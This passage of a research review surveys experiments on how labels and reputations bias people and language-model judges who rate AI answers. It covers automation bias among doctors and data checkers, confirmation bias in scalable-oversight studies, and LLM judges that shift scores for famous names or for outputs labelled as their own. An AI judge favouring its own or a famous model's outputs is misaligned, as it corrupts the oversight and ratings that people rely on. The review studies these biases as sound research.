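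A more important limit is that participants rated a chatbot as a whole and never had to approve or reject a particular answer. Someone can think a model is clever and still reject a bad answer from it. The experiment shows that descriptions change expectations, the first step towards false acceptance, but does not test whether those expectations lead people to miss mistakes.

Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. But voters there do not see the models' names until they have voted, so a model's reputation can affect a vote only if the voter recognises the model from its answer. Morabito and colleagues say that the benefit of hiding names is an open question. Their results apply more directly to feedback given in a chat app that displays the model's name.

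### "New" products and AI placebos

A label can raise expectations without making an explicit claim about quality. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) had 48 people try two computer mice, two keyboards, two search engines and two AI chatbots. The products in each pair worked identically and differed only in superficial features, such as colour and font, and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". The experimenters balanced product order and label assignment across participants, so neither could explain an overall preference for "new".

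Up to 77% of participants preferred the "new" version, though this is the highest share across the products, not a figure for chatbots in particular. Still, it shows how much a label can affect a choice between two things of equal quality. If raters split 77 to 23 between two equally good answers, the Bradley-Terry formula would score the preferred answer 1.2 points higher.

The ratings are harder to interpret. People rated the search engine up to 7.1% higher when it was labeled "new". For the chatbots, the ratings followed people's preferences instead of the labels, and people rated their preferred version up to 11.6% higher than the other. The label may have influenced the preference, which then influenced the ratings, much as liking for a lecturer influenced opinions of his accent. But people give higher ratings to things they prefer anyway, so the 11.6% doesn't measure the label's effect.

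Participants may also have guessed which version the researchers wanted them to like. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Dell and colleagues in which people favoured whichever of two identical options they thought the researcher had made. Paid raters could likewise favour a new model if they believe their client wants it to win. Believing that the new model is better would bias their ratings in the same direction, so an experiment that varies only the labels can't separate the two effects.

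People who were enthusiastic about technology were also biased. The labels had a small effect on performance too. People missed the target 9.7% less often with the "new" mouse and made up to 7.2% fewer errors with the "new" keyboard.

Researchers use the term "AI placebo effect" for cases where people do better, or feel that they have, because they wrongly believe an AI is helping them. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, tested for this effect with 28 students and an ordinary computer mouse. Each student clicked on targets under three conditions. In one, they knew the mouse was ordinary. In another, they believed a predictive AI was smoothing and speeding up the cursor. In the third, they believed an AI was adjusting the mouse in response to their heart rate and sweating, which a fake sensor under their left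 hand appeared to measure.

The students believed the story. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their expected performance 3.61 with the ordinary mouse, 5.57 with the predictive AI and 5.64 with the sensor. Their actual performance hardly changed. They missed 9.00%, 8.21% and 8.97% of targets, respectively, and a combined measure of speed and accuracy was almost identical in the three conditions. The effort they reported did not differ significantly.

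The students' opinions of the mouse are harder to interpret. In interviews, many described the imaginary predictive AI as smoother, faster or more intuitive. On a usability questionnaire, however, the students gave it 82.7 out of 100, compared with 83.2 for the ordinary mouse and 73.3 for the mouse with the fake sensor. One test found a significant difference between the three scores ($p = 0.02$), but the data did not meet its assumptions, and a more suitable test found no significant difference ($p = 0.10$). If the drop for the fake sensor is real, the awkward sensor may have caused it, or the students may have been disappointed after being promised so much.

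Disappointment would be an exception to the previous section's theory that higher expectations always raise ratings. If a product fails in an obvious way, people who expected more may judge it more harshly than people who expected little. The oversold group in the chatbot experiment also lowered their opinions after use, but those opinions may have only fallen from inflated to fair, not below fair. This suggests that a strong reputation might make raters of AI answers more likely to miss subtle mistakes but harsher on obvious ones.

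Earlier placebo experiments had mixed results. Von Felten and colleagues describe one by Kosch and colleagues in which people who thought an adaptive AI was helping them rated their own performance higher before and after the task, but did not perform any better. In another, by Denisova and Cairns, players found a game more immersive when they believed it included an adaptive AI. Other researchers have found faster reactions, or no difference in usability. The mouse experiment had only 28 students, so it could reliably detect medium-sized effects but not small ones.

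A computer mouse is also unusually easy to judge, because the user sees at once whether the cursor has gone where they wanted. Under the formula for combining evidence with expectations, expectations should therefore have little effect on the final rating. The same null result would be more surprising for a long legal answer.

### Choosing a model with a lower rating

People often form an expectation of a model by choosing it from a menu. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) offered 365 people in the United Kingdom a choice between two versions of a fictional chatbot called GREGALE, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. Both were really GPT-4o mini. About half of the participants also saw energy labels, which gave the five-star version an F and the three-star version a B.

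The share of people who chose the three-star version was only 4.7% without the energy labels and 39.3% with them. Among the 173 people who saw the labels, those who chose the three-star version were less satisfied with it than those who chose the five-star version were with theirs (a median of 5.33 compared with 6.00), and they thought its answers were worse (5.00 compared with 5.33). Both differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The two groups sent about the same number of prompts, so there is no sign that either group explored its chatbot more thoroughly.

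Klesel and Messer interpret this as a reverse placebo effect, in which low expectations made the experience worse. That may be right, but participants chose which version to use, and people who accept a weaker model to save energy may differ from those who insist on the best one. For example, they may be more critical of AI in general and so rate any chatbot lower. Restricting the analysis to people who saw the same energy labels does not solve this problem, because those people also chose their version. A better experiment would assign the three-star and five-star versions at random.

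### Labels that name a human or an AI

The most relevant experiment on false acceptance used a different kind of label. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people in the United States to judge the logic of 32 comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a known fallacy, a mistake in reasoning that makes an argument unsound, and the other half contained none. One of the fallacious comments argued that a fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. This mistakenly treats a tradition as proof that something is right.

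Each participant saw the same label on every comment. It named the author as a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance. A fifth group saw no label. In reality, people with AI assistance had written all of the comments. The participants rated how logical each comment was from 1 to 5, and the comments with fallacies received these average ratings:

| Label | Logic of comments with fallacies | Trust in the commenter |
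|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Labels naming a human as the main author raised the average rating of bad arguments by almost a full point compared with no label. This moved the average from below the middle of the scale to above it, which could turn a rejection into an approval if a rater had to choose between the two.

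This result is especially useful because the experiment included a group that saw no label, which the Hovland and Weiss experiment did not. People were no harsher when they saw the "AI" label than when they saw none. The whole difference came from people being more lenient when they saw the more trusted label, and that leniency would lead raters to accept a respected model's mistakes.

The labels had little effect on the ratings of sound comments, which averaged 3.84 overall. People who saw no label rated sound comments about 1.4 points above fallacious ones, while people who saw the "human" label rated them only about 0.5 points higher. The "human" label therefore reduced this gap by roughly two thirds, which made the ratings less useful for identifying bad arguments.

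The results don't quite match the weighted-average formula. If people read every comment equally carefully and then added some credit for a trusted source, sound comments should have gained too. The results fit better with people checking comments from a trusted source less carefully, since someone who skims a sound argument will still find it sound but may overlook the flaw in a bad one. The time people spent supports this explanation. Participants who saw one of the two labels with a human as the main author took about 25 minutes, while the others took just over 28, a difference of about six seconds per comment.

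People also seemed unaware that they were doing worse, since they were about equally confident whichever label they saw. Only the group without a label was significantly less confident about comments with fallacies than about sound ones (3.82 compared with 3.93). The main result held when Nahar and colleagues analysed only the 415 people who correctly remembered their label.

This result may not carry over to AI feedback. The labels identified the type of author but not the author's competence, and participants may have trusted the human because they thought a person would be more sincere. Participants knew they were looking for fallacies, and they encountered them far more often than most raters would encounter mistakes from a good model. Experts often disagree about whether a comment in this collection contains a fallacy. The effect is also much larger than in most experiments with human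 and AI labels, so a replication would be useful. The labels had little effect on the three language models that rated the same comments.

### Disclosure and the preference for AI answers

Many people prefer AI writing to human writing when they do not know which is which. *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It’s AI* (2025) reports an experiment with 846 people and 25 popular questions, most of them from Quora. For each question, participants chose between an answer by a person and an answer by one of four AI models. Half of the participants knew which answer was the AI's.

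Both groups mostly chose the AI answers. Knowing the sources made people slightly more likely to choose the human answer, with a logistic regression coefficient of 0.109, which corresponds to a shift of less than three percentage points.

Even this small shift is uncertain. The published analysis groups participants by gender to get a standard error of 0.051, but standard errors based on so few groups are often much too small. A rough calculation that treats all 3,206 choices as independent gives at least 0.07, which would make the shift statistically insignificant. The questions also had no agreed right and wrong answers, so if people moved towards a human answer after seeing the label, we can't tell whether it was the better one.

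Fiction shows a similar pattern. *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes an experiment in which readers struggled to tell AI stories from human ones and often rated the AI stories higher until they learned who had written them. These experiments use real human and AI texts, which differ in length and style as well as in their labels. Disclosure can affect the choice between them by making people harsher on the AI text, kinder to the human one, or both.

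An earlier study by Zhang and Gosline helps separate these possibilities. *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It’s AI* summarises the study as finding that people rated a text higher when they thought a human expert had written it, but that knowing an AI was involved made little difference. This matches the fallacy experiment, where people gave extra credit to the human but did not penalise the AI.

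Other experiments have found no clear effect of labelling a text as human or AI work. For *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two stories of about 200 words. They presented each story as the work of an American writer called J. Taylor, as the work of Claude, or with no author at all. The analysis covered 254 people, who each read one story. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. These differences were not statistically significant. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could easily have missed a small one.

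Todasco and Cesare left out the 43 people who could not remember the author correctly, so the remaining readers had taken in the labels. The labels also changed how long readers thought the story had taken to write. They typically guessed 148 minutes for J. Taylor and 6 minutes for Claude. Readers who imagined more effort tended to enjoy the story more, but the human label gave it no clear overall advantage.

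One reason may be that readers' opinions of AI differed. Their willingness to recommend a story by "Claude" rose by 1.17 points with each standard deviation of positivity toward AI, compared with 0.39 points for a story by "J. Taylor". Readers with a low opinion of AI preferred the human label, but those with a high opinion did not. An average effect close to zero can therefore hide real effects in people with different expectations. An experiment on raters should measure what each person believes about a model instead of assuming that a famous name impresses everyone.

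Inattention can also produce a null result. Hedrih (2026), in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, reports a German experiment in which labelling a short nutrition text as AI-generated made no meaningful difference to people's ratings. Only about 42% of those who read the labelled text reported afterwards that it had mentioned a source, so the experiment provides little evidence about readers who notice the label. But someone who works with the same chatbot every day is unlikely to overlook its name.

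### How the effects compare

The experiments described in most detail differ in their labels, their tasks and whether anyone knew in advance which outputs were flawed:

| Experiment | Label | Task | Direction of the effect | Known flaws? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morabito and colleagues | Stronger or weaker model | Working with a chatbot | Higher opinion of the "stronger" model before use, unclear afterwards | No |
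| Ma and colleagues | New or old | Trying identical products | Towards "new" | No |
| Von Felten and colleagues | AI support or none | Clicking with a mouse | Higher expectations, no clear change in ratings or performance | No |
| Klesel and Messer | Five stars or three | Working with a chosen chatbot | Lower ratings for three stars, but without random assignment | No |
| Nahar and colleagues | Human or AI author | Judging arguments | Higher ratings for bad arguments with a human as main author | Yes |
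| *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It’s AI* | Source shown or hidden | Choosing between answers | Slightly towards human answers, but uncertain | No |
| Todasco and Cesare | Human or AI author | Rating short stories | No clear effect overall | No |

Labels that make a model sound better generally raise people's expectations of it. There is weaker evidence that they also raise ratings after people have used the model, and that evidence is strongest when people must choose between identical products. Labeling a text as human-written tends to raise its ratings, though often by too little to detect. An AI label usually does little to lower ratings compared with no label. Most raters who train AI models already know that an AI wrote the answers, so the advantage of a human label would matter mainly when they compare AI answers with human ones.

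Only the fallacy experiment used outputs with known flaws, and it did not vary how competent the model was supposed to be. In the experiments that did vary this, people never had to accept or reject a flawed answer. A direct test would show people the same wrong answers, attributed to a strong model, a weak model or no model, and count how many they approved in each case.

The fallacy experiment also suggests that such a test should include correct answers, analysed separately from incorrect ones. If a respected model's name has the same effect as the human label did, raters will score its good answers about the same as other models' good answers and be lenient only towards its mistakes. A developer who tested only good answers would then miss the bias.

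## Experiments in which people review wrong AI answers

When experimenters know which of an AI's answers are wrong, they can count how often people accept the wrong ones. People accept many of them, even with professional training or plenty of time to check, and those who think well of AI tend to accept more. But these experiments rarely vary what people believe about the AI's competence, so they are stronger evidence that people often accept wrong answers than that an AI's strong reputation causes them to do so.

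### Twenty minutes of research per answer

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied scalable oversight, the problem of how people can check the work of AI systems that know more than they do. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers. The wording was new, so nobody could find the solution by pasting the question into a search engine.

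Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research, without help from any other AI, they gave a final estimate. The experimenters told everyone that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". GPT-4 had answered 36 of the 48 questions (75%) correctly.

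After about 16 hours of research each, participants favoured the right answer on 73% or 74% of questions, depending on their group. They would have scored 75% by accepting everything GPT-4 wrote.

People could get these scores without accepting every answer. Someone who scored 74% and rejected four of the wrong answers must also have rejected four or five of the correct ones. Such labels could still be more useful for training than blanket approval, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would see no benefit from the research.

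More worryingly, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for correct ones, so the research helped them tell the two apart slightly better.

People can reasonably become somewhat more confident in an answer when they search and find nothing against it. Suppose research exposes three in ten wrong answers and never casts doubt on a correct one. If someone starts 75% confident, their confidence should rise to 81% after finding no problem and drop to zero after finding one. Averaged over all the wrong answers, however, it should fall to about 57%. If it rises instead, the person is probably treating weak support as strong evidence, which Recchia and colleagues call confirmation bias. The result depends on only 12 wrong answers, though, so it may instead reflect misleading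 sources on those particular questions.

Participants' comments suggest that they accepted the AI's answers for different reasons. One person found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be right. This is the mistake in the example above, unless the search was thorough enough that it would have found a problem if there was one. Another could not follow the legal question and went with the AI because it was right more often than not. Relying on the model's record in this way is sensible for someone who has no better evidence.

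The experiment can't show how much the model's reputation contributed, because all participants read the same description of GPT-4's accuracy.

### Guidance, arguments and conversation

Half of the freelancers also received six suggestions from GPT-4 on how to check each of its answers. They scored 73%, while those without the suggestions scored 74% ($p = 0.19$). The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of about eight percentage points.

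A more sensitive analysis of people's confidence found that the guidance was slightly harmful ($p = 0.010$). People given the guidance gained less confidence in correct answers and were no more suspicious of wrong ones. But the harm appeared among the first 67 participants and not among the 39 who took part later, so it may not be a general effect.

Experts thought that only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions on the 12 questions it got wrong would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The figure was still only 55% for the suggestions that GPT-4 had marked as high priority.

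In an earlier pilot with 192 people and an older model, GPT-3.5, Recchia and colleagues tried a different kind of help. Participants answered four questions each and could chat freely with the model. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both possible answers, a format known as a one-turn debate. The model alone scored 75%. People who only chatted with it scored 69%, which was significantly worse than the model ($p = 0.003$). People who also read the arguments scored 73%, which was not significantly worse ($p = 0.37$). This is weak evidence that the debates helped, because these tests compare each group with the model rather than with the other group.

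Both results are less encouraging than those of a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a model answered hard questions better than either people or the model could alone. Bowman and colleagues thought that participants had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts, they found that on a test of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages (an average of 4.52, versus 5.60 for those who answered incorrectly). Accuracy was highest when people did not consult the model at all.

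They suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. With this strategy, the pair can score higher than either the person or the model alone without anyone catching a mistake. If a person knows 40% of the answers and the model is right on 70% of questions, both overall and among those the person doesn't know, the pair will score 82%. But the strategy doesn't protect against the model's mistakes on questions the person can't answer, and those questions become more common as people use models for harder work.

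The transcripts don't prove this explanation, because people may have sent more messages when a question was difficult. On a second test, about long stories that participants had no time to read, the number of messages had no clear relation to accuracy. People could hardly have known those answers already, so this strategy can't explain good results there.

### Checking an AI's data entries

People also often accept wrong answers in work that is simpler than law or surgery. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people in the United States checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked the statement as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the statements themselves and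 planted the errors. They scored only the last seven tables, where four of the statements were wrong.

#### People who like AI missed more errors

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants completed a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those more favourable to AI accepted more wrong entries and were less accurate overall, even after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Participants who had not taken the survey performed about as well as the more favourable half of those who had.

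This correlation is consistent with high expectations causing false acceptance, but doesn't prove it. People who are sceptical of AI may also be more careful in general, or better at reading tables. The survey also measured attitudes to AI as a whole, and someone can welcome automation without expecting this particular system to be accurate.

The sceptics' higher accuracy also depended on how many errors the researchers had planted. Sceptics marked more entries as wrong, including more correct ones. With four errors in seven entries, rejecting every entry would score 57% and accepting every entry would score 43%. If only one entry in ten had been wrong, the sceptics might still have missed fewer errors, but their extra false alarms could have made them less accurate overall.

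#### The first three entries made no difference

Beck and colleagues also randomly varied how competent the AI appeared. The first three entries were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This had no meaningful effect on how participants judged the remaining seven.

This result is the experiment's most direct evidence on whether expectations cause people to accept wrong entries, and it counts against the idea. But the early entries may not have changed anyone's expectations. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have had firm opinions of AI, or may have judged each entry independently. Participants also missed many errors, and the errors they missed couldn't have lowered their opinion of the AI.

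#### Extra work and extra pay

Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they marked an entry as wrong. They marked fewer entries as wrong than the other half did, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct entries.

In a direct comparison, accuracy was slightly higher when people had to enter the right figure (68% versus 66%, $p = 0.028$). In a regression that adjusts for people's characteristics and the time they took, accuracy is about the same, but the fall in corrections remains. People who had to enter the right figure missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, so overall accuracy doesn't show the increase in false acceptance. A rating form that requires a written explanation only for rejections could push raters towards approval in the same way.

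Offering a bonus did not help. Half of the participants could win £0.75, on top of their base pay of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%. Perhaps the prize was too small or seemed out of reach, or people were already doing their best.

The time people spent had almost no direct correlation with their accuracy, but the regression linked longer times with fewer missed errors and higher accuracy, as well as more false alarms. People spent about as long on wrong entries as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), so the errors did not generally make them slow down to check more carefully.

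### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical experiments make it possible to compare novices with experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard way of describing how suspicious a breast image looks. Every image came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These were the results, with the group sizes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher:

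| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The novices did almost as well as the experts when the suggestions were correct, but much worse when the suggestions were wrong. They were also significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that made an image look more suspicious than it was.

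The difference between the last two columns combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones. If novices working alone would have been right 50% of the time, for example, wrong suggestions would have lowered their accuracy by 30 points rather than 60. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that the error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use and that no patient's care depended on the readings.

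*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller study that measured the harm more directly by having nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless as a possible aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when they worked alone but only 23% when they saw the AI's marks. For moderately experienced readers, the figures were 60% and 47%. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% either way. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so this isn't enough to conclude that wrong AI marks don't affect experts, especially as they did affect experts in the mammogram study.

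An AI can also mislead doctors by failing to raise an alarm. In an experiment Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain typically found 71% of a set of cancers without AI, but 39% when they used an AI that had missed those cancers. The students in Skitka's experiment also missed more events when the computer aid gave no alert.

A doctor using a language model has to evaluate a written diagnosis, which is closer to what a rater does. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on using language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

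Graders who didn't know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning. Doctors given the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given the planted errors averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, doctors in the second group lost about 28 points on those cases. That group also named the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

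Training therefore did not prevent the problem. It may have reduced the problem, but the trial had no group of untrained doctors for comparison. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether doctors did worse with flawed recommendations than they would have with none.

Besides accepting a model's bad answers, people can fail to benefit from its good ones. Sánchez describes an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on difficult cases. Doctors who could consult it scored 76%, barely more than the 74% of those who couldn't. The trial did not establish why, but the doctors may have asked the wrong questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

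### Following a faulty chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people adopt a chatbot's mistakes on short reasoning problems designed to suggest a wrong answer. In the best-known example of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first of three experiments, 121 people solved seven problems alone and 238 could ask a chatbot for help. On each problem, the chatbot was randomly set to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

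People who choose to consult a chatbot may already be stuck, so the 79.8% doesn't show how often it led people to abandon a correct answer. A comparison with people working alone, who got 45.8% of the problems right, is more informative. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The wrong answers therefore lowered scores by about 14 points on average, including the many problems on which participants didn't open the chat. If having access made no difference on those problems, the drop was about 27 points on the problems where they did open it.

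Access to the chatbot also made people more confident in their answers (77.0% versus 65.3%), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Their confidence did not fall significantly as they faced more wrong answers. Like the participants in the fallacy experiment, they seemed not to notice that they were doing worse.

In another experiment, Shaw and Nave offered some participants 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after each problem whether they had got it right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92.2% versus 87.6%), so they had not simply become suspicious of it.

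This seems to conflict with the emissions experiment, where the bonus failed. One difference is the feedback, which showed people when they had accepted a wrong answer. The payments were also more certain, since everyone earned something for each correct answer. Shaw and Nave gave payment and feedback to the same people, so the experiment can't separate their effects. At least part of the benefit probably came from greater effort, because these people also did much better on a problem they solved without the chatbot (64.2% correct versus 42.4%). Raters who judge difficult answers often can't receive such feedback, because nobody knows the right answer yet.

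### Why some errors get through more often

In the emissions experiment, how often people caught errors depended heavily on the type of error. They caught 82% of the errors in which a number had the wrong digits and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Anyone who compares the entry with the table can see the first two kinds, but someone who misunderstands the rules can look closely at the third kind and still miss it.

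This fits the weighted-average formula, under which expectations have more influence when an answer is hard to judge. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also concludes that people defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to verify. But people would miss errors that are hard to spot even if expectations had no effect. A person who doesn't know the reporting rules would miss the same mistake in a colleague's work. To measure the role of expectation, an experimenter would have to test whether changing the AI's reputation makes more difference for hard errors than for easy ones.

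Expertise probably helps because it makes an answer easier to judge. The freelancers could do little more than guess at the legal, medical and Lojban questions at first, so they had few grounds for disagreeing with GPT-4. An experienced radiologist can recognise that a feature marked by an AI is harmless. On the reasoning problems, people with higher scores on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the chatbot's mistakes. But experts and novices may also differ in how much they trust AI, and none of these comparisons separates the effect of trust from that of skill.

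The length of the AI's good record might explain why ten correct suggestions preceded large effects in the mammogram study while three correct entries had no effect in the emissions experiment. Someone who expects an AI to be right 80% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had already seen 20 of its answers, should expect 83% accuracy after three correct answers, 87% after ten, and 70% after three wrong ones. A few examples don't change an established opinion much, though the wrong ones should have had some effect on people who noticed them.

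The mammogram study can't confirm this explanation, because all of the radiologists saw the same ten correct suggestions and might have followed the later mistakes just as often without them. Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes an experiment in which the order of correct and incorrect suggestions did not affect whether doctors accepted later ones. But Beck and colleagues cite work by Nourani and colleagues in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. People don't need to see a long record of correct answers before they follow a system's mistakes, since they followed most of the faulty chatbot's mistakes even though about half of its answers were wrong. Most of them had presumably formed an opinion of chatbots long before the experiment.

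### Being swayed by an answer without trusting its source

People can also accept a wrong answer without thinking highly of its source. One possible reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first value or answer one encounters. A radiologist who sees "category 4" next to an image may look for signs of category 4 and settle on it, even if the number came from a stranger. An explanation can have a similar effect by making one solution easy to imagine without bringing the alternatives to mind.

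Two medical experiments suggest that the answer itself has some influence on reviewers. In one that Sánchez describes, the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human expert. This is evidence against doctors being especially susceptible to AI advice, but it doesn't rule out an effect of trust, because they may have trusted both sources equally. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes stronger evidence from the other experiment, in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even when they had been warned that the system was unreliable. The warning may still have made them follow the advice less often.

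In two of the experiments, people with a higher opinion of AI accepted more mistakes, which anchoring alone would not explain. Among people who consulted the chatbot in the first chatbot experiment, each additional standard deviation of trust in AI was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. But Shaw and Nave measured trust after the problems, so people who never noticed the chatbot's mistakes may have come to trust it more. The emissions experiment avoids this problem because it surveyed people before the task, but neither experiment randomly assigned levels of trust.

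Raters have to read an AI's answer to judge it, so any influence the answer itself has on them is present whichever model they think wrote it. A model's reputation adds to false acceptance only to the extent that people approve the same wrong answer more often when they think a better model wrote it.

Anchoring might weaken if people made their own judgement before seeing the model's answer, but they would need to know something about the subject. The freelancers estimated an answer to each question before they saw GPT-4's, and their confidence in its wrong answers still rose. Recchia and colleagues also point out that a judge who can guess a model's answer might be biased before reading it. For example, a rater who knows that a famous model usually favours one side of a question could already lean that way.

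## Experiments with language models as the raters

Developers now use language models for much of the rating, both to rank chatbots and to supply preference labels for training, because these model judges cost far less than people and often agree with them. A judge's prompt can name the author of a text, just as an app's screen can for a human rater, and its training data contain many opinions about AI in general and the best-known models.

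Model judges are also convenient experimental subjects because they keep no memory between conversations. An experimenter can therefore show the same judge the same text under every label. A person who has rated an essay can't rate it again as if for the first time, so most label experiments with human raters have to compare different people.

### Famous names

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a short blog post for each of ten titles. All three models then judged all 30 posts with no author named, with the true author named, and with two sets of false names. The models voted for the best post under each title and scored every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

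The name "Claude" generally helped a post and the name "Gemini" hurt it. Gemini voted for its own posts 45% of the time when they were unlabeled, 11% when they were labeled as Gemini's and 51% when they were labeled as Claude's. Claude voted for its own posts 60% of the time when they were labeled as Claude's and 18% when they were labeled as Gemini's. Labels shifted votes by up to 50 percentage points, but scores by no more than 12 points out of 100. When two posts are about equally good, a small bonus for a name is enough to decide a vote.

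In at least one exception, Claude still voted for its own posts 54% of the time when they appeared under the name "ChatGPT" and Gemini's appeared under the name "Claude". The experiment also changed all three names at once, so a post could gain votes because its own label improved or because a rival's got worse. There were only ten titles, and one published vote share, 1.34%, is impossible with ten votes, so the judges must have voted repeatedly on the same posts. Repetition makes the results for those posts more precise but gives no information about other posts. Saraf and colleagues report no significance tests.

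A larger experiment with newer models found smaller effects. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing in four of his own documents from 0 to 10. He changed only the filename, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude", and collected 10,944 ratings. Compared with filenames that named Popov or nobody, filenames that credited an AI lowered GPT's scores by an average of 0.09 points and Gemini's by 0.20, and raised Claude's by 0.12. On average, no judge strongly favoured its own name.

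The effects on some individual documents were larger than these averages. Claude scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own name than under its rivals' names, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower. Popov describes his effects as small compared with the earlier study's shift of 12 points out of 100, which would be 1.2 on his scale. But that was the largest shift in the earlier study, and Popov's largest difference between two labels on one document was 0.85, so the two experiments' results differ less than his comparison suggests.

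### Reputation or self-preference?

Claude may favour posts labelled "Claude" because Claude has a good reputation, because the name is its own, because it recognises its own style, or because the posts are better. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations.

To remove the effect of writing style, Chae and colleagues had the judges evaluate choices instead of writing. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. All ten then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. But some models made better selections than others, and some judges gave higher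 scores overall. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for both and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores, the average preference for a judge's own selections was 0.003 points. With those two judges included, it was 0.18.

For the second experiment, they paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally when blind, one its own and one another model's. They showed each selection under two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model". Because neither label named a model, no model's reputation could affect the scores. These were the averages:

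| Who really made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

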